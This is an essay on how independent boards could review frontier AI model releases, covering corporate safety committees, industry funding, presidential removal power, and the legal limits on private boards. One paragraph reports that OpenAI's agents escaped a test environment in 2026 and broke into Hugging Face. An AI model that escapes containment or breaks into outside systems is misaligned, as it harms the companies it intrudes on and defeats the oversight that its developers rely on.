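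The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change, and they used that power to obtain conditions from OpenAI.

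Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On paper, it can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On these questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

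The committee is less independent in how its members are appointed. They are directors of the nonprofit, and nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Members who serve on both boards have to judge releases by the company whose business they oversee. The California agreement bars Kolter from the company's board. Both states wanted at least one more director to serve only the nonprofit within a year, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records the condition as at least two such directors, including the committee's chair. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reported in September that OpenAI had yet to name the second. OpenAI had meanwhile added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, to both boards.

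The nonprofit can change the committee's authority but must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change, which makes it hard to weaken the committee quietly. The notice requirement does not itself give the attorney general a veto, though a breach of the agreement could lead to a court case.

The company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. This rule is generous, but it only helps if the nonprofit uses it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members work part-time. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever its directors receive, plus any other safety information that reaches them. He sees far more than an outside reviewer would, although management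 still prepares most of what a board reads.

The public learned only through a lawsuit that the committee had used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had halted or altered a release, citing confidentiality, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. He later testified, in Elon Musk's case against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that the company had not resisted. This is the best evidence that a company's own board can slow a release, but it is unclear which models the committee delayed, for how long, and why. OpenAI may not have resisted because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

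The committee's role in the events of 2026 is less clear. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about this or earlier containment failures, though OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

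When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report (Beaumont, 2026), attributes the delay to concerns among the company's researchers and does not mention the committee. The committee may have demanded the delay, agreed to it or merely heard about it. The public cannot tell which because, as Just Security points out, the committee's decisions are not public. If executives made the decision alone, they could also reverse it alone, unless the committee objected.

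### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust tries to influence the people who run the company and does not review models itself. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect some of the company's directors. The number of directors they elect has risen over time, and those directors now form a majority of the board.

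The trust is fairly independent in its appointments and finances. Anthropic set it up with five trustees and says its arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Existing trustees pick new ones "in consultation with" Anthropic, so the company can influence the choice but does not make it. The Class T shares carry no right to profits, and a trustee would gain nothing from a hurried release. Members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist whose October 2026 appointment CNA reported in *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. People with such careers can risk displeasing a company, though they are better qualified to judge its directors than its test results.

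The trust's security is more doubtful. In July, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, complained in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the trust's governing agreement was secret, that trustees served only one-year terms, and that shareholders had poorly understood powers to override them. A trustee who opposed the company could therefore lose the position within months.

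Anthropic disclosed more in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The trust can elect and remove a majority of directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors because the trust controls the board. It adds that the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

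If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could replace directors, and the board could then dismiss the chief executive or order him to stop the release. This might take weeks, and the model could be on sale by then. The threat of being replaced may still make directors more careful. Anthropic's board also has a two-member committee for safety and risk, but neither the committee nor the trust is known to have a veto over individual models.

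### Boards that companies ignored or closed

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, created a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve either company's deployment of models above a certain capability, such as GPT-4. Each company could in principle restrain the other, but both wanted to sell products based on the same models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Companies can easily evade an approval requirement when the reviewers depend on them to disclose what they are deploying.

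In March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an outside body whose members it had chosen. Schuett and colleagues recount that Google closed the council a week later, after employees and others objected to some of the members. Google could have closed it at any time, including in response to criticism of one of its products.

Members of a board without formal protection can still resign. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, did so in 2022 after the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations embarrassed Axon into pausing the project, but a board can use this method only once.

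OpenAI's directors had much more legal power in November 2023. The nonprofit's board then controlled the whole company, and on 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

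Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that public-interest teams inside AI companies will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. OpenAI's directors had this legal independence when they dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but most of them still lost their seats, because the company could not function without its staff or easily do without Microsoft's money. Employees might be less united in defence of a single model release than they were in defence of the chief executive. But many of them own shares, so a board that blocked a very valuable model could face the same kind of revolt. A board established by statute would be harder for employees to defeat, because they could not escape its jurisdiction by moving to another company in the same country.

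### Meta's Oversight Board

The longest trial of outside review at a technology company is the Oversight Board, which Meta (then Facebook) launched in 2019 to decide disputes about what people may post on its platforms. The board has 20 members from around the world (Oversight Board, 2026). Users or Meta can submit cases, and the board selects a few for panels of five members to decide. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta. It can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must respond to but need not follow.

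The funding gives the board some independence from Meta. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the board, and Meta cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to add more when the money runs low. Verdict reported that Alan Rusbridger, a board member and former editor of The Guardian, was asked whether members' salaries would create a conflict of interest when they came up for reappointment. He replied that they were not there to please Facebook, and that his colleagues were "quite bolshie". That may well be true of the current members, but it doesn't address the incentives of later ones.

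In its early years, the board often ruled against Meta. According to Lawfare, it had published 53 rulings when users had brought it nearly 3 million appeals, or 0.0018 per cent of them, and had overturned Meta's decision in almost 80 per cent of those rulings. The board chose unusually difficult or important cases, so this rate does not apply to Meta's decisions as a whole, but it shows that members were willing to contradict the company that had created their jobs.

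By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos report that, by the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations fully or partly. The figure is hard to interpret because minor changes count as much as major ones, and partial adoption counts as much as full adoption.

The board has had much less control over Meta's large decisions. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax several of its rules on speech. The board could not block the change because its binding power covered only individual posts. A spokesman for a group of critics called the Real Facebook Oversight Board said the members had been sidelined and should resign together, according to Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025). His group had expected the board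 to be powerless from the beginning. The board's record on individual posts is better than he allows, but he was right that Meta had kept the most important decisions for itself.

Yoshino and Lemos nevertheless think AI companies should copy much of the design. They want overseers who can make binding decisions, control their own membership and have funding the company cannot withdraw. Members should come from many parts of the world, serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The overseers should apply standards the company cannot change for convenience, such as international human rights law, and publish their reasons. The company should have to respond publicly to both advice and binding decisions.

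Most of these recommendations follow from the four tests, and Yoshino and Lemos know from experience which details matter. They also have a stake, because they belong to the institution they recommend and its reputation would benefit if others copied it. The same is true of their colleague Nossel, whose *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) draws on her experience on the board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. Yoshino and Lemos credit her with the earlier criticism that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism and recognises no rights for users.

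The comparison with AI is weakest on cost. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, so its compliance with such orders is poor evidence of how a company would respond to an order to withhold its best model. Meta's board also generally rules after the company has acted, and a mistaken ruling is seldom disastrous. Yoshino and Lemos concede that the technical questions differ but argue that the problem of restraining a powerful private company is fundamentally the same. If they are right, the history of Meta's board suggests that the founders of an AI review board should give it binding power over the costliest decisions from the start, because the company will be least willing to hand those over later.

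### What industry money does

A review board for several companies would probably also depend on industry money, since testing frontier models is expensive and the companies have the most to spend. Other industries provide better evidence than AI does about the effects of this dependence.

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's plan, gets its money from the stockbrokers it oversees, but its rules require public governors to outnumber those from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which the interests of public governors change until the board pays less attention to public priorities. For example, a retired professor with no ties to finance might join the board and later accept a seat at an investment firm. So a board has to check for conflicts throughout a member's term.

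Credit rating agencies are the usual example of what can go wrong when companies choose and pay their own reviewers. The agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the borrower has usually chosen the agency and paid for the rating. Before 2008, banks that packaged home loans into securities could hire whichever agency gave the best grade. The US federal commission that investigated the financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given a top rating by one agency, Moody's, in 2006 were later downgraded.

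Some of this was honest error, because the agencies had underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An earlier change in who paid for ratings shows the effect of payment more clearly. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) examines the 1970s, when Moody's already charged borrowers but its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

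Drug companies have also paid the FDA to review their products since 1992, and their fees now supply nearly half of the agency's budget. But a company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot take the drug to a more lenient American regulator. This removes the incentive that did the most damage in credit ratings. The industry instead influences the FDA through the terms of the fees, which the agency negotiates with the companies every five years before Congress renews them. In return for the money, the FDA accepts targets for how quickly it reviews applications. Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before these review deadlines later had more safety problems than others, though FDA staff disputed some of the data.

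These cases suggest that who pays matters less than whether the payer can choose the reviewer or change the payment. An AI company that hires its own auditor, as the White House Accord allows, is like a bank choosing a rating agency. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers, at a rate fixed in law, would be closer to the FDA's fees. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal goes further. It would keep industry money away from anyone who defines what counts as "safe" or "tested", and let companies pay only for shared testing equipment and software. This would protect the standards, but someone else, most likely the taxpayer, would have to pay the people who write them.

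Members' personal interests matter too. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of the FDA's drug committees between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it as members without ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were about five times as high. If a member without ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting for a drug, the chance would be about 60 per cent for the first group and 83 per cent for the second.

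Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. Their interests may have cancelled out, or they may have been prominent experts whom everyone wanted to hire. The study does not prove that money changed anyone's vote, since companies tend to recruit advisers who already like their products. The reason makes little difference to a board, because a member who favours the applicant will bias the vote either way. Zhang and colleagues found no such link with conflicts of interest, but they examined whole committees rather than individual votes.

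Her result may not support a board whose members have ties to several AI companies. Those members might well be fair between OpenAI and Google, but all the developers may want easier tests or quicker approvals, and on those questions each tie would bias members toward the same outcome.

### Where to find unconflicted experts

The most practical objection to strict independence is that it would exclude nearly everyone who understands frontier models. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that companies own almost 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Academics often need a company's computers for their research. Even METR receives computing credits from developers whose models it tests, and Paul Christiano, a possible adviser to the industry's planned standards authority, is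 on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The objection is valid, but past employment is a weaker tie than current employment. Pham-Kanter found the largest effect among people who were advising only the company under review. A board could accept a former employee who had sold their shares, and exclude them from cases involving their old employer. Selling shares in a private company can be difficult, though a public listing like the one Anthropic plans makes it easier. Excluding members makes it harder for a small board to get enough votes.

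A waiting period between working for a developer and serving on the board, in either direction, would address the risk that members favor a company they hope to work for. If it lasted two years, however, new members would arrive with outdated knowledge, because the leading model changes within months. A ban on returning to industry would also deter younger researchers, who would give up very high pay for a short public appointment. The board could compensate them, at considerable expense, or rely more on people near the end of their careers.

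Hatheway would rather increase the supply of experts. She proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding from governments and philanthropists. They would test models before and after release and publish the results. According to an August 2026 commentary in Fortune, the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have a similar effect by creating a market for independent verification, which would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Either approach would take years to train enough people. A commercial market would also bring back the problem of the rating agencies if developers could choose their verifiers.

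The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would have outside evaluators work inside the companies. Working there every day, they would learn things that submitted reports leave out, but they would also make friends with the people they assess. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, stresses that testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools. According to the article, a paper she co-wrote also warns of capture and of rules that protect established companies from competition.

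AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of auditors chosen by developers. An insurer could lose money if it underestimated a model's risks, so it would have reason to hire good evaluators and take their warnings seriously. The approach works best for losses that the insurer can estimate and afford. The insurer would have less reason to worry about a catastrophe that cost far more than the policy limit.

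A board could also separate advice from voting. People who currently work for developers would explain the evidence and answer questions, but only members without such ties would vote. The voters might not notice when an expert left something out. To reduce that risk, the board could let a competitor's engineers question the developer's account, as long as they saw no trade secrets. It could also give the voting members their own technical staff, who would have to be good enough to work for a frontier developer and be paid accordingly.

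## Independence from government and the legal limits on delegated power

A board that is independent of every AI company may still depend on the politicians who appoint it. A president might want an American model approved so that it goes on sale before a Chinese rival, or rejected because of a grudge against the company that built it. If the president can fire board members at any time, they have a reason to vote the president's way, whatever the tests found. A secure term of, for example, seven years lets members vote on the evidence without risking their jobs.

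The same security protects members with poor judgement. If the board keeps refusing safe models or approving dangerous ones, neither voters nor the officials they elect can remove its members.

U.S. Supreme Court justices argued over this trade-off in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, wrote that some decisions should depend on expertise and the public good as well as on who holds office. Chief Justice John Roberts replied for the majority that when officials answer to one elected president, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that officials who escape the president's control often fall under the influence of Congress instead.

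Secure terms do not guarantee expertise either. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with Roberts, noted that William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner in the leading case on the subject, was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race. Humphrey seems to have owed his appointment mainly to party loyalty, and he had close ties to timber companies that the FTC had investigated.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

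In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that President Wilson could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it ruled against Franklin Roosevelt, who had dismissed Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. By statute, a president could remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court upheld this limit, reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court more than that of the executive. Congress went on to create dozens of similar commissions, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

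The Court gradually abandoned this reasoning. In 1988 it accepted that the FTC's powers were at least partly executive. In 2010 and 2020 it struck down limits on dismissing the members of an accounting board and the director of a consumer finance agency. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him by six votes to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

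Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. He pointed to the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue in the name of the United States. A federal commission that could refuse to license an AI model would also be carrying out a mandate from Congress against a private company, so the president could almost certainly remove its members at will.

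The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld limits on dismissing the central bank's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). That tradition goes back to the national banks of the 1790s and 1810s. The majority relied on this history, and an AI commission has nothing comparable. Its supporters could still ask, as Sotomayor did, why only monetary policy should have such protection.

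Congress has more freedom with a body that only investigates. Roberts distinguished the power to enforce the law from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate. The president might be unable to dismiss the members of a panel that tested models and reported to Congress, but they would probably lose that protection if Congress let the panel block a release.

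Congress could also try placing the experts lower in a department, as "inferior officers" whom a department head appoints and supervises. Older rulings allow some limits on dismissing such officers, but the Congressional Research Service thinks those rulings may now be in doubt. Even if they stand, a superior who answers to the president would supervise the panel's work.

None of this applies to a state board, because the ruling concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution. California could give board members fixed terms if its own constitution allowed it, at least until Congress overrode the state's AI laws.

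### A commission whose members the president can dismiss

A president could dismiss commissioners over a decision he disliked, or tell them beforehand what he expected. Congress can still make this harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member of the minority party.

But a voting rule can also give the president a new way to influence decisions. Suppose a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and every decision needs four votes. If the president dismisses the two opposition members, the remaining three cannot decide anything. That would block every release if the law requires the commission's consent, or let every model through if the law presumes consent at the deadline. If Congress instead based the required number of votes on the number of members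 in office, the three members from the president's party could decide alone. The FTC had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled.

The dismissals also affect people below the commissioners. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule made it easier to remove people from tens of thousands of additional federal posts. A commissioner who resists pressure might still lose the staff who understand the tests.

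The federal bodies that already test AI have little protection from the White House. Trump's June 2026 order makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for setting up the classified tests. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, writes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. According to Tech Policy Press, news broke days after the order that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

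Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in evaluating AI, told Fortune (2026) that she feared model evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a review body will produce findings of military value and could become a subsidiary of the intelligence services without their usual protections. But if it avoided those services altogether, it might miss dangers that only they could recognise.

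A scheme that rests on a presidential order can also disappear at short notice. Tech Policy Press reports that Trump cancelled an earlier version of the order an hour before he was due to sign it, because he thought it might slow innovation. It contrasts this with the FDA, which does not drop an approval requirement because a drug company finds it inconvenient. The contrast supports the need for a statute, but the president has always been able to dismiss the FDA's commissioner. The agency developed its habits of independence over decades, and a new AI commission would start without them.

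### Gadinis's alternative

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that the removal ruling weakens every plan for a federal AI regulator. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet department is in place, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office that can block a release. Gadinis points out that the official in charge would work for the president under either plan. Gadinis proposes that a private body write safety standards and that independent auditors check whether each company followed them.

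His model is accounting. In 1973 professional bodies founded a committee in London to write international accounting standards. It remained a club of those bodies for about 25 years, until the SEC, the American securities regulator, refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who could join the board, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

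Gadinis thinks AI companies already have much of what such auditors would inspect. Microsoft's process for reviewing sensitive uses of its technology, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once led the company to refuse to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. He concedes that no independent party checks whether such processes take place as described.

The best reply is that the accounting committee, his own example, reformed because a public regulator refused to recognise its work, and companies follow its standards because governments require them to. A compulsory AI standard would also need a law and an agency to enforce it, and the president could dismiss the agency's leaders. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) makes a similar point about FINRA, noting that it enforces laws passed by Congress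 and works under the SEC's supervision. The paper also cites the advocacy group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support.

They would prefer a new expert agency, which would have the weakness Gadinis identified. His own plan would have it too if the standards were binding, but interference would take longer. A president can dismiss a commissioner in a day, whereas an agency replacing an established private standard would usually have to propose a rule, hear objections and defend its reasons in court.

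The comparison with accounting has another weakness. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that accountants work from established principles, while AI researchers still disagree about what terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" mean. There is no established profession of independent AI auditors, and some firms that check AI systems also sell consulting services. The value of an audit depends on the standard it applies, and a private body writing the first AI standards would have to make many choices that accountants settled long ago.

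### What a private board may decide

Congress could let a private board, whose members the president does not appoint, decide whether to approve a model. But under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give private people coercive power over others unless a public agency is in charge.

The doctrine limiting the delegation of government power to private groups took shape in two Supreme Court cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let large producers and miners' representatives fix wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a new law under which private boards proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

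*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) applied the principle to a body much like the proposed AI boards. FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a small brokerage, through a fast procedure that would have taken effect before the SEC had reviewed the case. The federal appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unconstitutional and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the firm had a chance to obtain full SEC review. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) explains that expulsion can effectively end a broker's business, so FINRA was doing more than disciplining a member of a private club. The ruling was preliminary, and it still allowed FINRA to hold its own hearing before the SEC's review.

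The Supreme Court took a similar approach in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. It upheld a scheme in which a private company helps run a subsidy fund for telephone and internet services, because the company advises the Federal Communications Commission and the commission makes the decisions. An agency may also need the power to rewrite a private body's rules. In 2022, an appeals court ruled against the authority that regulates horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not change the authority's rules, and Congress quickly gave the FTC that power.

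Suppose Congress bans frontier models from the US market unless a private board certifies them, and the board votes against certifying one. After *Alpine*, the safest design would treat that vote as a recommendation to a public agency. The agency, which would already have approved the tests, would examine the evidence itself. The refusal would become final only if the agency agreed, and the developer could then go to court.

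The difficulty arises before the agency decides. Alpine was already in business, so preserving the existing situation meant letting it continue, whereas for a new model it would mean delaying release. A court might consider a few weeks' delay much less harmful than expulsion, or it might conclude that the private board was in effect banning the model during that time. Frazier would have Congress set fixed deadlines for the agency's review and decide in advance whether a developer could release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. Temporary release could work for a model that a company hosts, but published weights could not be recalled if the developer lost.

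Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, thinks a private board is now the best protection against political interference. Under his April 2026 proposal, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, only the board could dismiss its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Developers would elect the industry's representatives. Each new candidate for an independent seat would need the support of a majority of those representatives and a majority of the sitting independent members. The supervising agency could veto candidates for independent seats but would not choose them.

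This would protect the members' jobs but not their decisions, because the agency must be able to overrule the board and the president can dismiss the people who run the agency. Thomas would make the agency give reasons, hear public comments before rewriting a rule, and stay within the subjects listed in the statute, with the courts settling disputes. A president could still get a refusal reversed, but the agency would have to explain publicly why it disagreed with the experts.

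Congress could not avoid the problem just by calling a government board private. The accounting board in the 2010 case was formally a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appointed its members, and both sides accepted that it was part of the government. Courts would probably also treat an AI board with a permanent majority of government appointees as part of the government.

Frazier also doubts that a private board would stay independent for long. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman said the government would keep a loaded shotgun behind the door while the stock exchanges regulated themselves. In 1975, after the limits of self-regulation had become clear, Congress widened the SEC's power to review and change the exchanges' decisions. Frazier expects government oversight of an all-purpose AI board to grow in the same way, with each new check adding some of the delay a private board was supposed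 to avoid.

He would divide the work among several private bodies, each under an agency with expertise in its subject. The cybersecurity body would answer to CISA and the biology body to the Department of Health and Human Services. Public agencies would keep the power to block a model. This would place supervision where the expertise is, but CISA's recent losses make it a doubtful supervisor. An evaluator's independence from the president has limited value if the agency that must act on its findings has too few experts to understand them.

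### Free speech and model licences

A licensing law could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. When Trump signed the June order, the White House said that government oversight of all new models "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (Fortune, 2026).

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking before a court has found anything unlawful. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a cinema manager convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law gave exhibitors too little protection against a mistaken or slow decision. It held that a censor must issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, that the censor must prove the film is unprotected, and that the court must decide promptly. Other rulings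 require definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the message.

If these rules applied to AI models, many approval schemes would fail. A law that let a board refuse any model it considered "unsafe" would be too vague, and a law without a proper deadline for the decision would also fail. The law could not place the whole burden of proof on the developer. A board would have to name the dangers that justify refusal, decide within perhaps a few weeks, and defend its decision in court. The judge would have to master difficult and possibly classified evidence very quickly.

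Whether the rules apply depends partly on whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the best precedent for developers, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption source code abroad. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the code was speech and that the licensing system lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code can be protected speech.

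Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code. Programmers read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody can read billions of weights to learn what their developer thinks. Weights are closer to a working machine, although researchers publish and study them to exchange knowledge. Even if weights count as speech, the government may have more freedom to regulate what they do than what they express. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it online, because the ban targeted the program's function.

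The outputs look more like ordinary speech, because they are words and pictures that people want to read and see. A developer can also argue that training a model to answer in a certain way expresses editorial choices. But no person composes or intends a particular answer. In a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI's chatbots, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold at that early stage that the chatbots' output was speech. Even if a chatbot has no speech rights of its own, users might still have a right to receive its answers.

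The grounds for refusal may matter more than the status of weights or outputs. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permit system for large events in parks without requiring all the *Freedman* safeguards, because the permits did not depend on what people planned to say. A board that refused a model because it could break into computer networks would have a good argument that its decision was similar. A refusal for spreading misinformation or giving biased political answers would put the board much closer to a film censor. This is a strong legal reason to limit a board to a few physical and technical dangers, and to include short deadlines and quick access to a court even if the Constitution turns out not to require them.

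### The Meroni doctrine in Europe

In the European Union, the main limit concerns how much discretion a body receives. It comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), in which an Italian steel company objected to charges under a subsidy scheme for scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let bodies set up under Belgian private law run the scheme. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use, but not wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy.

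The judges have since applied this less strictly to public agencies. In 2014 they upheld the EU securities regulator's emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The legislation specified when the regulator could act and whom it had to consult, and courts could review its decisions. The EU is more cautious about delegating power over medicines. The European Medicines Agency evaluates a new drug and gives an opinion, but the Commission grants or refuses the licence.

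A European AI board could follow either example. It could probably refuse a model that failed a precise test set in legislation, such as a test of whether the model helps a novice make a known pathogen. But *Meroni* would be a serious obstacle if the board had to decide whether a model's benefits to European industry outweighed an uncertain risk of cyberattacks. The safer course would then be to advise the Commission and let it decide, as the AI Act's scientific panel already does.

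## What gives a small board the right to decide

Even if a board satisfies every constitutional limit on its powers, why should nine specialists decide which models millions of people may use and how much danger everyone else must accept? Accurate and independent judgement would make such a board useful, but usefulness alone does not give anyone a right to decide for others.

A board is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to decide, and in the sociological sense if people believe it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) draws the same distinction for states: a state has de facto authority if people generally obey it because they think it has a right to rule, whether or not they are correct. A board of famous scientists might win public trust while doing whatever the labs wanted, and a careful board might lose it after one unpopular refusal. A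 poll therefore can't settle whether a board deserves trust, but trust still matters in practice because companies and politicians can more easily defy a board that nobody trusts.

### Participation, procedure and results

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, identified two sources of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, mainly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve people's problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added "throughput", which concerns the procedure between participation and decision, including how open it is and whether it involves the people affected.

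An expert board has little input legitimacy because nobody elects its members. Scharpf did not think this was fatal. According to Moravcsik and Sangiovanni's *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, he pointed out that all advanced democracies delegate decisions to constitutional courts, central banks, prosecutors and technical agencies. Voters tolerate this partly because they value the results.

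An AI review board would find it harder to demonstrate results than a central bank, which can publish the inflation rate every month, because the board succeeds when an attack does not happen. In its early years it would have to rely more on public participation and sound procedure. In Schmidt's account, good results can partly make up for weak participation. Good procedure cannot replace either of them, although bad procedure can discredit both. A board with good procedures would therefore still need some connection to the public.

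### Knowing best and being the boss

The usual argument for an expert board is that specialists should decide whether a model is safe to release because the answer depends on technical facts that they know best. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sets out the general version in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), in which political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule.

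Specialists understand AI evaluations better than most voters, though the record of expert panels suggests they often disagree. The weakest step in the case for letting them decide is the inference from knowledge to power, which the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in a debate on Cato Unbound (2006). By that reasoning, he argued, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true, and a powerful enough church could settle the matter for itself. Estlund thinks expertise can justify power only if people with a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones, could accept the claim to expertise.

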